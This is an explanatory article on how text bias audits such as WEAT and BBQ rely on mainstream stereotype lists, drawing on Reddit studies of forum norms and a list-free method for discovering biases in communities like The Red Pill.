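# How the biases of online subcultures differ from mainstream ones, and what standard bias audits miss

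## What a bias audit of text measures, and where its list of biases comes from

A bias audit of text measures how far the language about one social group differs from the language about another, either in a body of writing or in the output of a computer system trained on it. Auditors usually start from a list of known stereotypes and test for them one at a time. One standard test checks whether words for men are more closely associated with words for science than words for women are. On The Red Pill, a Reddit forum about dating and "sexual strategy", a central belief is that women oppress men. An auditor could run the science test on the forum's comments and get a valid result without detecting that belief. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) cites this belief as an example of how a community's biases can directly contradict common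 opinion.

Bias in text is a systematic difference in the words and judgements that writers attach to one social group compared with another. Auditors focus mainly on groups that share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, religion or ethnicity on which the law restricts discrimination. Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" more loosely, for any prior information that a system brings to a decision, including harmless preferences such as one for flowers over insects.

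An online subculture is a group that interacts online and shares norms, values and vocabulary that partly differ from those of the surrounding society. Reddit hosts many of them because it consists of topical forums, called subreddits, with their own moderators and rules. A subreddit's name is written with the prefix r/, as in r/TheRedPill. Researchers developed the standard audits on general-purpose corpora, which are large text collections meant to represent a language broadly, such as collections of news articles or a crawl of the web.

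### Words as lists of numbers

The best-known audits of the 2010s examine word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software learns these numbers from the words that appear around it, so words with similar uses have similar lists. This method relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which people use a word capture much of its meaning.

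Real embeddings often have about 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In a small, made-up collection of text, the first number for each word counts how often it occurs near talk of the office, and the second counts how often it occurs near talk of the household. "He" gets (24, 7), "son" gets (4, 3), "she" gets (3, 4) and "daughter" gets (7, 24). "Career" occurs only near office talk and gets (10, 0), while "family" occurs only near household talk and gets (0, 10).

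Each pair of numbers is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper, and two words are close if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this. Multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine for "he" and "career" is 240 / (25 × 10) = 0.96, and for "he" and "family" it is 70 / (25 × 10) = 0.28. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The length of the arrows doesn't affect the cosine, so "son" doesn't get a lower one for being much rarer than "he" in this example.

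These embeddings give each spelling a single arrow, which mixes all the word's senses. If a few thousand forum members use a common word in their own sense, that sense barely affects the word's arrow in an embedding of the whole web, because everyone else's uses far outnumber theirs. Ferrer and colleagues therefore trained a new embedding on each forum's own comments, though each one rests on far less text.

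### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It is a predefined test, meaning it checks only associations its user has listed in advance. The user supplies two sets of group words, X and Y, which name the groups to compare, such as "he, son" and "she, daughter". The user also supplies two sets of trait words, A and B, which stand for things a group might be associated with, such as career and family.

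The first step gives every group word w an association score, its average cosine with the A words minus its average cosine with the B words:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

With "career" as the only A word and "family" as the only B word, the invented example gives these scores:

| Group word | Cosine with "career" | Cosine with "family" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
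| he | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| son | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| she | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| daughter | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The second step compares the groups. The male words average 0.44 and the female words −0.44, a difference of 0.88. Dividing by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.50, gives the effect size:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

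Here d is 1.76. Its largest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the words in one group share one score and all the words in the other share a different one.

The last step is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. The test pools the group words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words allow six divisions, with differences of 0.88, 0.48, 0, 0, −0.48 and −0.88. Only the real division reaches 0.88, so p is one in six, or about 0.17, which is far above the usual cut-off of 0.05 despite the very large effect size. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect in WEAT does not guarantee statistical significance. With eight words in each set, there are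 12,870 divisions, and p can fall below 0.0001.

Caliskan and colleagues tested careers against families with eight male and eight female first names, eight career words and eight family words. Using a ready-made embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, they found an effect of 1.81, with p at about 0.001. For science against arts, the effect was 1.24. That test used the science and arts words as X and Y and the male and female words as A and B, reversing the roles but keeping the same logic. The distances also reflect a pattern outside the text. The closeness of 50 occupation words to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015.

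The p-value, however, concerns only variation between words. An embedding pools everyone's text, so it can't show how writers differ. On a small forum, a few prolific posters could produce the same result as a thousand members who agree. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

For subcultures, the most important gap is that the formula includes only the words in the four sets. Suppose that writers in the invented collection use "oppressor" in exactly the same contexts as "she", so that its arrow is also (3, 4). The cosine between the two words is then 1, the maximum. The effect size stays at 1.76 and the p-value at 0.17, because "oppressor" is in none of the four sets.

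### Where the trait words came from

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychology, most of them from the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test, which was designed to detect attitudes that people hold without noticing or would rather not admit. The subject sorts words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In the race version, the subject first sorts first names as Black or White American, then sorts other words as pleasant ("lucky", "honor") or unpleasant ("poison", "grief"). Next, the two tasks alternate on the same keys, so that Black names and pleasant words, for example, share the left key. The names then switch keys, and the subject repeats the combined task with White names and pleasant words sharing a key. If the subject sorts faster with one pairing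 than the other, the experimenters infer a stronger association.

A test like this needs words that subjects understand immediately, because stopping to wonder what a word means spoils the timing. Greenwald and colleagues took the pleasant and unpleasant words from published norms. For their first experiment, on 32 psychology students at the University of Washington, they chose names of flowers, insects, instruments and weapons that they judged familiar to such students and impossible to misclassify. This requirement excludes in-group vocabulary, the words or meanings that mainly members of a community use and understand, unless the subjects are members.

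The career and family words come from a later and much larger study, *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald, 2002), which put short versions of the IAT online and collected some 600,000 completed tests in 19 months. The visitors were self-selected, and many came after television coverage. Among those who gave their details, 77% were White and 62% were women. The words for "career" were "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career", which mostly suggest corporate office work. Across 38,797 usable tests, visitors associated men with these words and women with words such as "home", "wedding" and "relatives", with an effect size of 0.72.

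The science item has an even more local origin. In *Math = Male, Me = Female, Therefore Math ≠ Me*, Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald studied college students. They explain that they contrasted maths and science with arts and language because American higher education divides subjects that way, with separate verbal and maths sections in the SAT entrance test and separate Bachelor of Arts and Bachelor of Science degrees. The contrast made sense for students about to choose a major, but it is less obvious why it should be a main division on a dating forum.

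The maths item seems to have changed meaning between the website data and Caliskan and colleagues' paper. They compare their maths result with a human effect of 0.82 from about 28,000 people. In the website data, those figures belong to a test of whether visitors preferred maths or arts, not whether they thought of maths as male.

Caliskan and colleagues deliberately chose IATs about "general societal attitudes, rather than those of subpopulations". In a first version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), they stressed that they had never made up a word list of their own. They wanted to show that ordinary text carries attitudes psychologists had already documented, and with borrowed lists nobody could accuse them of picking words to fit. They reproduced every association they tried.

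The problem arises when others use the same lists to audit any kind of text. A clean result then means only that the audit did not find a few stereotypes familiar to American psychologists around 2000. The text may still contain other biases.

WEAT's formula accepts any words, and Caliskan and colleagues suggested using it to compare demographic groups through text written by their members. An auditor who knows what The Red Pill's members believe can put "oppressor" and "victim" in the trait sets and run the test. That works for a forum whose beliefs journalists and academics have already described. For an obscure community, the auditor would first have to know which biases to test for and which words members use to express them. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, make this their main argument for a discovery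 method, which starts from the group words alone and searches the whole vocabulary for words near them.

### Three kinds of dependence on mainstream culture

Researchers now rarely use embedding tests to audit language models. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) sorts current benchmarks into sentence templates with a gap for a group word, multiple-choice questions, and open prompts to which the model writes a full answer. Multiple-choice tests are still in regular use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, includes BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, alongside a test of political even-handedness. The formats have changed a lot since WEAT, but mainstream expectations can still enter an audit through its list of biases, the corpus on which researchers validated it, and the people who judge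 its labels.

*BBQ* (2021) covers nine categories of bias that matter in US contexts. A typical question describes a 72-year-old and a grandson taking seats at a concert hall, then asks who was hearing impaired, with "not enough information" among the answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes that the biases in BBQ concern protected categories as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission defines them. Those categories are a sensible basis for auditing a product sold to the American public, but a belief peculiar to one forum gets a question only if the people who wrote the benchmark had heard of it and thought it worth including.

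An audit method's dependence on the corpus used to validate it is easier to miss. Researchers test a method on text where they already know roughly what it should find, and so far they have mostly used general-purpose text. Caliskan and colleagues repeated their ten tests on an embedding of about 100 billion words of Google News, and nine gave significant results. The exception, on young and old people's first names, gave an effect of −0.08, and they point to the small number of names and their rarity in the news as reasons. Even in the far larger web crawl, they had to drop some African American names because they were too rare. A forum is orders of magnitude smaller than either corpus, so a missing effect there may reflect too little data as easily as an absence of prejudice. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues also validated their discovery method partly on mainstream text, by confirming that it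 recovered biases from Google News that were known from earlier work. This is good evidence that the method finds mainstream biases in mainstream text, but it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong on slang.

Then somebody has to decide which associations count as stereotypes, or as harmful. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presented an early automatic search for biases and used a crowdsourcing study to check whether its results matched common human stereotypes. By that standard, a prejudice that only a small community holds looks like a software error.

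This dependence can remain even when the others are removed, as a recent study shows. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. They looked for traits that appeared together more often than chance would allow, without starting from a list of stereotypes. To keep their own cultural assumptions out, they had 247 people in the United Kingdom rate the harmfulness of each association on a five-point scale, and counted it as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more. People in the United Kingdom therefore decided what was harmful even in stories written in Hindi or Arabic.

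A panel of outsiders would find a subculture's own words even harder to judge. On one Reddit forum, "red pill" alludes to the film *The Matrix*, and swallowing it means accepting that society has disadvantaged men, not women. A rater who has never read the forum could see the phrase next to words for women and find nothing objectionable.

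## Political forums on Reddit: how a group keeps norms of its own

*Quick, Community-Specific Learning* (Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, 2020) examines how political forums on Reddit keep their norms, the informal standards of behaviour that members mostly follow. It reports that an automatic classifier labelled as toxic 4.2% of the comments made from May to July 2017 on r/NeutralPolitics, a heavily moderated forum, compared with an average of 22.2% across Reddit's political forums. From July to October that year, r/uncensorednews was 14.3 percentage points above the average. Toxicity in both forums changed little from month to month, although new people kept joining.

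A forum that keeps its own manners as members come and go might keep its own prejudices in the same way, so its biases could differ from society's for years. Sociologists have several explanations for how groups develop their own norms, and these lead to different expectations about bias.

### Different from society, or opposed to it

Sociologists have never agreed on what a subculture is. Grinnell College's *Subcultural Theory*, an introductory guide, traces the idea to the Chicago School of the 1920s, whose members studied gangs and poor neighbourhoods. From the 1960s, the Birmingham School in Britain interpreted the clothes and rituals of groups such as Mods and Skinheads as working-class resistance to mainstream values. Critics objected that the Birmingham researchers read meanings into style without spending time among the people who wore it. The same objection applies to auditing a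 forum from a downloaded file of comments.

In *Rethinking Subculture*, Fine and Kleinman (1979) criticised other sociologists for confusing subcultures with subsocieties, treating a body of shared customs as a fixed set of people, and for depicting subcultures as uniform and unchanging. They argued that customs spread through interaction, since people belong to several groups at once, know people in others and follow the same media. People who identify with a group also have a reason to take up its habits and values. A Reddit user could pick up The Red Pill's vocabulary from a video or a friend without posting there, and a regular poster could ignore much of it. If this is right, a forum's biases should overlap a good deal with society's, differ on some points, and turn up outside the forum too. The account gives no reason to expect them to be the reverse of mainstream beliefs.

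In *Contraculture and Subculture*, Yinger (1960) reviewed more than 100 works, found three clearly different meanings of "subculture", and proposed the word "contraculture" for norms that emerge in situations of conflict, as distinct from the norms of groups that simply live somewhat differently, such as a region or an occupation. A group in conflict with society could be expected to hold the opposite of the mainstream view on whatever the conflict is about. The Red Pill's belief that women oppress men fits this pattern.

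A predefined test can detect a bias that reverses the mainstream one. If a forum's members associated women with careers and men with the home, WEAT's effect size would be negative instead of positive, and the auditor would notice. The test is more likely to miss beliefs about subjects that its word lists don't cover.

People can also agree with a mainstream norm and break it anyway. Matza and Sykes (1961), in *Delinquency and Subterranean Values*, return to their earlier argument that delinquents mostly accept that delinquency is wrong but find ways to excuse it, such as denying responsibility or describing an injury they caused as rightful revenge. Matza and Sykes were not writing about prejudice, but their idea applies easily to political forums. Members of a forum like this would condemn sexism in general but excuse it in particular cases. Their average word associations might look quite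 ordinary, with most of the bias in the excuses.

Linguists use a related concept, the discourse community, for a group of people, often from different backgrounds, who share goals or interests and develop their own ways of communicating about them. In *Reflections on the concept of discourse community*, Swales (2016) revised the criteria he had first published in 1990. Members acquire a special vocabulary and a sense of what counts as good work, and they leave things unsaid because everyone already knows them. Swales, a birdwatcher, quotes an email in which "SEO" means short-eared owl rather than search engine optimisation, its usual meaning on the web. An auditor can allow for such private meanings by training an embedding on the group's own text, as Ferrer and colleagues did. Unstated beliefs are harder to audit, because no method that counts words can find a belief that nobody writes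 down.

Swales's criteria give no reason to expect inversion. They fit a hospital ward or a birdwatching club and, he adds, Al-Qaeda and price-fixing cabals. But he does predict that people adapt how they talk and behave as they move between discourse communities, without becoming different people. Researchers can check this prediction on Reddit.

### Anonymity and conformity

Most people on Reddit write under invented names. According to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), when people can't see each other as individuals and their membership of a group is prominent in their minds, they think of themselves more as members and follow the group's norms more closely. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity* (2016) calls this shift in self-perception depersonalisation. Psychologists had long supposed that anonymity instead frees people from norms, which would make it hard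 for an anonymous forum to keep any.

Postmes, Spears and colleagues tested the model in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2001) by exposing groups to cues for either efficient or helpful behaviour, then having them work on a task by computer. Only the anonymous groups, not the identifiable ones, solved it in the way the cues suggested. A 1998 meta-analysis by Postmes and Spears had already found little support for the idea that anonymity makes people break norms, according to AURA Lab's *Social identity model of deindividuation effects*.

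SIDE predicts how closely members will follow a norm, but not what the norm will be, so anonymity should strengthen courtesy towards women on one forum and contempt for them on another. According to AURA Lab, the main criticism of the model is that its predictions depend on which identity is prominent. A person on a political forum might be thinking as a conservative, a Texan or a father, and unless researchers measure this beforehand, they can explain almost any result after the fact. Spears (2021) stresses in *Social Influence and Group Identity* that it also matters how strongly someone identifies with the group. A visitor who comes to argue with the regulars, for example, has little reason to conform.

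### Four explanations for a stable forum

Rajadesingan and colleagues used the same data to compare four ways a forum can keep its norms, which earlier researchers had mostly studied one at a time. The first is self-selection, where people join forums whose habits they already share. The second is learning before the first post, where newcomers read the forum or its rules, work out what is normal there and adjust. The third is learning after the first post, where they respond to replies, votes and removals. The fourth is selective retention, where newcomers who fit in stay and the others leave.

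To find political forums, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise political comments. They kept forums that had at least 5,000 commenters and in which the classifier marked more than half of 2,000 sampled comments as political. These included r/Conservative and r/democrats, but also r/wisconsin and r/PoliticalHumor, which a hand-made list might have left out.

Rajadesingan and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its toxicity score estimates how likely general raters are to judge a comment rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.5, and defined a forum's norm as the percentage of toxic comments among those its moderators had not removed. For newcomers, they also included removed comments they could recover, because they wanted to know what each person had been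 willing to post.

The data run from April 2017 to February 2018. Rajadesingan and colleagues looked for periods of at least three months in which a forum's monthly level varied by no more than two percentage points and its average was more than two points from the average for all political forums. They found such a period for 65 forums. They then measured each process by subtraction. The table gives the results in percentage points for the two forums described above, and a slope for all 65.

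| Process | Subtraction | r/NeutralPolitics (18.0 below average) | r/uncensorednews (14.3 above average) | Slope, 65 forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Newcomers' toxicity in other political forums the month before joining, minus that of people who did not join | −2.9 | +4.2 | 0.284 |
| Learning before the first post | Toxicity of newcomers' first comments in the forum, minus their toxicity in other political forums the month before | −13.2 | +10.4 | 0.591 |
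| Selective retention | Toxicity of first comments by newcomers who posted again that month, minus that of newcomers who did not | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.098 |
| Learning after the first post | Toxicity of all first-month comments by newcomers who posted again, minus that of their first comments | +0.7 | −0.9 | about 0 |

The slope is the size of each effect per point of distance from the average. For a forum 10 points more toxic than average, it implies that newcomers were already about 2.8 points more toxic than people who stayed away. Their first comments in the forum would be a further 5.9 points more toxic than their earlier comments elsewhere.

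Learning before the first post is therefore the largest effect, about twice the size of self-selection. Both subtractions include the newcomers' earlier toxicity, which cancels out when they are added, so the sum is the whole distance between people who didn't join and a newcomer's first comment. On r/NeutralPolitics the sum is 16.1 of the 18 points. On r/uncensorednews it is 14.6, slightly more than the forum's own distance from the average. The match is only approximate because the subtractions describe the average user, while the forum's level describes the average comment. Newcomers have little left to learn after their first post, and the two later effects were not statistically significant on these two forums or on almost any of the others. This surprised Rajadesingan and colleagues, because most earlier research had focused on what happens after people join.

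A few prolific posters can't account for the result, although they could if it came from a word embedding. The statistical model limits each person's influence, and leaving out the most active 5% of users hardly changed the slopes.

Comparing newcomers' toxicity in other political forums in the month before and the month after joining tests whether the adjustment carries over. Toxicity elsewhere changed by −0.1 points for people who joined r/NeutralPolitics and +0.3 for those who joined r/uncensorednews, neither distinguishable from zero, and the line through all 65 forums was flat. People who became much politer on r/NeutralPolitics kept writing elsewhere as they had before, as Swales would expect. However, a month is a short time, and a later section covers the evidence on whether users changed after joining r/incels.

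### How far to trust "learning"

The subtraction cannot establish that newcomers learned a forum's norms, or how quickly. Rajadesingan and colleagues had no record of what people read. Some newcomers may have followed a forum for a year before posting, so that they learned slowly but seem from outside to have learned suddenly. Others may have learned nothing and only responded to the tone of the thread. Someone who replies angrily to an angry comment in an angry thread may do the same on any forum, and the subtraction would give the same result.

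The study doesn't test SIDE either. Everyone in it wrote under the same conditions of anonymity, so there is no identifiable group for comparison. The model predicts quick conformity, but ordinary imitation would also produce it.

A more practical difficulty is that many comments are missing. Moderators of the political forums removed about 1.4 million comments in the period, and Rajadesingan and colleagues could not recover 57% of them. More than 90% of the missing comments had disappeared within 30 seconds, probably because of automatic filters. If a filter deletes a newcomer's rude first comment and the newcomer tries again politely, the second attempt looks like a well-judged first comment. This could exaggerate learning on the stricter forums. It can't explain why newcomers to the ruder forums matched the norm by being ruder than usual, because deleting rude comments would make them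 look more polite.

The choice of forums also limits the conclusions. Rajadesingan and colleagues picked forums that had kept a distinctive level of toxicity for months, so their results describe how forums maintain such a level but can't show how often they fail to. The main comparison included a newcomer's first comment only if the person had posted in another political forum the month before. That leaves out people for whom the forum was their first contact with politics on Reddit, and they might be the most open to its influence.

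Toxicity is only one norm, and an unusually visible one, since a newcomer can judge a forum's tone from a dozen comments. Rajadesingan and colleagues contrast it with the convention on r/NoSleep that commenters must treat every story as fact, which takes longer to grasp.

### Which rules Reddit's forums share

Moderators enforce many norms besides politeness, and the comments they remove are a record of those norms. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 English-language forums had removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For each forum, they trained a classifier to tell removed comments from ones that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments to estimate which ones each forum's moderators would have removed if they had been posted there.

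Next they grouped forums whose classifiers tended to agree. A topic model sorted the removed comments into topics by their words, and three people read ten comments from each topic to identify the norm those comments broke. They called a norm "macro" if nearly all the forums enforced it, "meso" if a group of forums did, and "micro" if only one did. They found 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms.

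Norms against misogynistic slurs and against racist and homophobic hate speech are macro. "Mansplaining" is a violation only in a group of six forums, most of them about video games. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants is a violation only in a group made up of r/videos, r/OldSchoolCool and r/gifs, where mockery of religion and nationality is also a violation. The norm against Islamophobia is therefore meso, although it covers only three of the 100 forums. Rajadesingan and colleagues cite the study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues as placing it at the micro level, which the study's tables contradict.

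The method does not show either that Reddit is united against misogyny or that it is mostly indifferent to Islamophobia. Its macro norm concerns misogynistic slurs, and the example comment is a string of insults. Chandrasekharan and colleagues sometimes shorten this to "misogyny", which is much broader. A calm argument that women are disloyal by nature contains no slur, and no norm on the list clearly covers it.

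"Nearly all" also leaves room for exceptions in the forums where they would matter most. The macro norms come from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove, so a norm can qualify even if up to four forums don't share it. One of the 100 forums was r/incels, and the published lists don't show whether its classifier was among those that would have kept the comments.

A classifier can learn a norm, such as one against Islamophobia, only from comments that somebody posted and a moderator removed. If nobody posts anti-Muslim comments on a knitting forum, its moderators have none to remove, and the forum appears to have no such norm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call norms that go unseen in this way passive norms. Their search for meso norms also favoured comments that one group of forums would remove and the rest would keep, so it shows how forums differ but misses much of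 what each one forbids.

The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 71.4%. The three readers couldn't name the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics. One possible reason, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, is that the readers were outsiders and lacked background knowledge.

### How closely related forums differ

Removals show what moderators forbid, while votes give some idea of what the other members like. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses votes to compare 13 forums about gender, politics, science and finance, with comments from 2019 to 2023. It applies the return potential model, from 1960s social psychology, which plots how much approval a behaviour earns against how much of it a person shows. For instance, a little sarcasm may please a group, while a lot would annoy them.

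Raw votes can't produce such a curve, because a sarcastic comment may do well for its timing or content rather than its sarcasm. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite comments in five versions, for example from "very toxic" to "very supportive", without changing their content. A second model, trained separately on each forum's votes, predicted how each version would do there. In tests on pairs of real comments, this second model picked the more popular one about 74% of the time.

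Forums on the same subject differed in the comments they preferred. On r/askscience, where people put questions to scientists, the model predicted the most approval for serious and supportive answers. On r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it, the model predicted much less approval for supportive answers. In all 13 forums, it predicted at least somewhat more approval for supportive comments than for toxic ones. This seems to conflict with Rajadesingan and colleagues, who found almost no correlation (0.028) between a comment's votes and its toxicity. But real votes also depend on everything else about a comment, which may hide a preference about tone. The predicted votes avoid this problem, but they are guesses about comments that no member wrote or voted on.

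Park and colleagues also followed people who posted in more than one forum. When users of r/wallstreetbets, which is known for crude slang and reckless trades, posted on the more sober r/stocks, their average formality score rose by 0.131 and their supportiveness score by 0.092. On r/wallstreetbetsnew, a breakaway from the original forum, the same scores rose by only 0.018 and 0.013. So people adjust their writing to the forum on financial topics as well as political ones, and they adjust much more for some forums than for others.

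Park and colleagues found that people who posted on both r/republican and r/democrats behaved much the same on each. Preferences for humour and supportiveness also followed the same pattern in both forums, rising steeply around the 2020 US presidential election and then declining until 2023.

### Norms of conduct and biases about groups

Republicans and Democrats on Reddit can have similar styles and still hold different opinions of immigrants. All three Reddit studies mainly measured conduct rather than opinions. Evidence that a forum has its own norms is not enough to show that it has its own biases, and the studies' results show that inferring biases from norms can go wrong in both directions.

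Forums with opposite views can share norms of conduct. One of the macro norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues identify concerns opposing political views about Donald Trump. Moderators remove comments for or against Trump depending on the forum, so the same norm protects opposite opinions. The researchers group r/The_Donald with r/hillaryclinton and r/socialism. Another group contains r/incels, r/atheism and r/conspiracy, along with r/Android and r/fantasyfootball. They warn that forums in a group resemble each other in what moderators remove, but not necessarily in what members normally write. An auditor would therefore learn very little about the prejudices of r/incels from studying r/Android.

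Forums with very different manners can also share a prejudice. A toxicity score doesn't record whom a comment targets. Suppose that 22% of the comments on each of two forums are toxic, and that members of one direct their abuse at women while members of the other direct it at bankers. The two forums get the same score. A third forum, where members politely agree that women can't reason, shares the first forum's prejudice but scores best of the three because only 4% of its comments are toxic.

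ValueScope doesn't close the gap, because none of its six dimensions (politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity) concerns a social group. Park and colleagues chose them with the help of GPT-4 and people who knew the forums. The rewriting step could also remove the prejudice an auditor is looking for, since a model may make a comment's opinions more acceptable while changing its tone. Expert annotators said "politically correct" wording was one of the strongest clues that a comment was machine-written.

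It is still reasonable to argue that the pressures that make newcomers match a forum's tone should also make them match its claims about women or Muslims. SIDE supports this argument because it applies to any norm a group has. Rajadesingan and colleagues remove one objection by showing that a forum can stay distinctive as people come and go. It is therefore plausible that a forum has lasting biases of its own, but they would still have to be measured.

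The same subtractions could do this if researchers already knew which trait to look for and replaced the toxicity score with, say, the share of comments that describe women as deceitful. The results might well differ. People probably choose a forum more for its opinions than for its tone, which would make self-selection larger. More of the learning might come after the first post, because a theory about the sexes with its own vocabulary takes longer to absorb than a level of rudeness. Carry-over would be harder to interpret, because researchers reading comments on other forums couldn't distinguish a person who keeps a new belief but stays quiet about it from one who never adopted it.

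## A method that searches for biases without a list, tried first on news text

The studies of political forums measured traits that the researchers had picked in advance, such as toxicity or humour. When outsiders don't know a community's prejudices, a discovery method can suggest which traits to measure. Four researchers at King's College London presented such a method at a conference in 2021 (Ferrer and colleagues) and published a revised version in a journal in 2023 (Ferrer-Aran and colleagues). Both versions score every word in the community's vocabulary by how much closer it is to one set of group words than to the other, then sort the highest-scoring words into themes.

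### Scoring every word

Ferrer and colleagues removed special characters from a forum's comments, converted the text to lower case and trained word2vec, a widely used program for making embeddings, on it. The program represented each word with 200 numbers and discarded words that appeared fewer than ten times. The Red Pill dataset had 2.8 million comments, about 150 million words, written by 106,161 people between 2012 and 2018.

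For gender they used eight group words on each side: "sister, female, woman, girl, daughter, she, hers, her" and "brother, male, man, boy, son, he, his, him". They averaged the arrows in each set to get one arrow for women, c₁, and one for men, c₂. The bias of any word w is the difference between two cosines:

bias(w) = cos(w, c₁) − cos(w, c₂)

A positive score means that the word leans towards women, and a negative score means that it leans towards men.

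The invented two-number embedding used earlier to explain WEAT also shows how this method differs. The average of "she" (3, 4) and "daughter" (7, 24) is (5, 14), and the average of "he" (24, 7) and "son" (4, 3) is (14, 5). "Oppressor", at (3, 4), has a cosine of 0.955 with the women's average and 0.834 with the men's, so its bias towards women is the difference, 0.121. WEAT did not measure the word, but this method ranks it without anyone having to think of it first. "Family", with a bias of 0.605, would rank well above it.

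The choice of bias formula seems to matter little. Ferrer and colleagues compared theirs with a common alternative called direct bias by listing the 300 most biased adjectives on The Red Pill under each. The overlap they reported works out to about 277 of the 300 words, for both women and men.

### Sorting the words into themes

In the conference version, the researchers kept only adjectives and nouns, and on Reddit they concentrated on adjectives because these often carry a judgement. They chose how many words to keep based on the distribution of scores. For r/atheism, they compared Islam with Christianity and kept the 300 adjectives most biased towards each.

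Ferrer and colleagues then grouped these words with k-means, a standard clustering procedure. It places a chosen number of centre points among the arrows, assigns each word to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set the number of clusters at 15% of the number of words, so 300 adjectives gave 45 clusters.

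The clusters get their names from the UCREL Semantic Analysis System (USAS), a tagger that sorts English words into 21 broad fields and many narrower categories, such as "Power, organizing" or "Judgement of appearance". Each cluster takes the category that occurs most often among its words. USAS has no category for some slang, such as "dateable" and "fugly", so a cluster without any category takes the label of the nearest cluster that has one. On The Red Pill, "interracial" was an unlabeled cluster of its own and took "Relationship: Intimate/sexual" from the cluster "lesbian, bisexual". That label may be a fair guess about how members use the word, but confirming it would require reading their comments.

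Finally, the researchers ranked the categories by how many clusters each one labelled and compared the two groups' rankings. They also averaged the sentiment of the words in each category, using a program that scores words from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive).

### Adding frequency to strength

The conference version selects words by strength of bias alone, so very rare words can reach the top of the list. "Tactician" had the third-strongest bias towards men of any adjective on The Red Pill, yet it occurs only 29 times in those 150 million words. A single member could have written every instance. "Gurian", which looks like a surname rather than an adjective, came sixth with 16 occurrences.

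Ferrer-Aran and colleagues replaced strength with salience, which combines strength and frequency. R(w) is the word's frequency rank, with 1 for the commonest word, and |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary:

salience(w) = (1 − (R(w) − 1) / (|V| − 1)) × (bias(w) / largest bias in the vocabulary)

The first factor falls from 1 for the most common word to 0 for the rarest. The second is 1 for the most biased word. The formula uses ranks instead of raw counts because a few words in any language are far more common than the rest and would otherwise dominate the list.

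The Red Pill has a vocabulary of 59,712 words. The strongest published bias towards women is 0.245, for "bumble", the name of a dating app that the software wrongly tagged as an adjective. Its frequency rank is 8,778, so its salience is (1 − 8,777/59,711) × (0.245/0.245), or about 0.85. "Casual" has a weaker bias of 0.224 but is more common, with a rank of 1,834, so its salience is higher, at (1 − 1,833/59,711) × (0.224/0.245), or about 0.89.

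| Word | Leans towards | Bias | Occurrences | Frequency rank | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bumble | women | 0.245 | 648 | 8,778 | 0.85 |
| casual | women | 0.224 | 6,773 | 1,834 | 0.89 |
| flirtatious | women | 0.205 | 351 | 12,305 | 0.66 |
| unicorn | women | 0.186 | 8,536 | 1,541 | 0.74 |
| visionary | men | 0.265 | 100 | 22,815 | 0.62 |
| quintessential | men | 0.245 | 219 | 15,722 | 0.68 |
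| tactician | men | 0.229 | 29 | 38,426 | 0.31 |
| legendary | men | 0.183 | 400 | 11,481 | 0.56 |

These calculations combine bias scores and ranks from the conference paper with the formula from the journal paper. The conference paper lists only words the software tagged as adjectives, so some noun or verb may have a larger bias than 0.245 or 0.265. If so, every salience for that gender would shrink by the same proportion, and the order would stay the same.

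The correction gives common words more weight, but not in proportion to their frequency. "Casual" is ten times as common as "bumble" but gains only about 14% from the correction. Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so even "tactician" is more common than a third of the words on the forum and keeps about a third of its weight.

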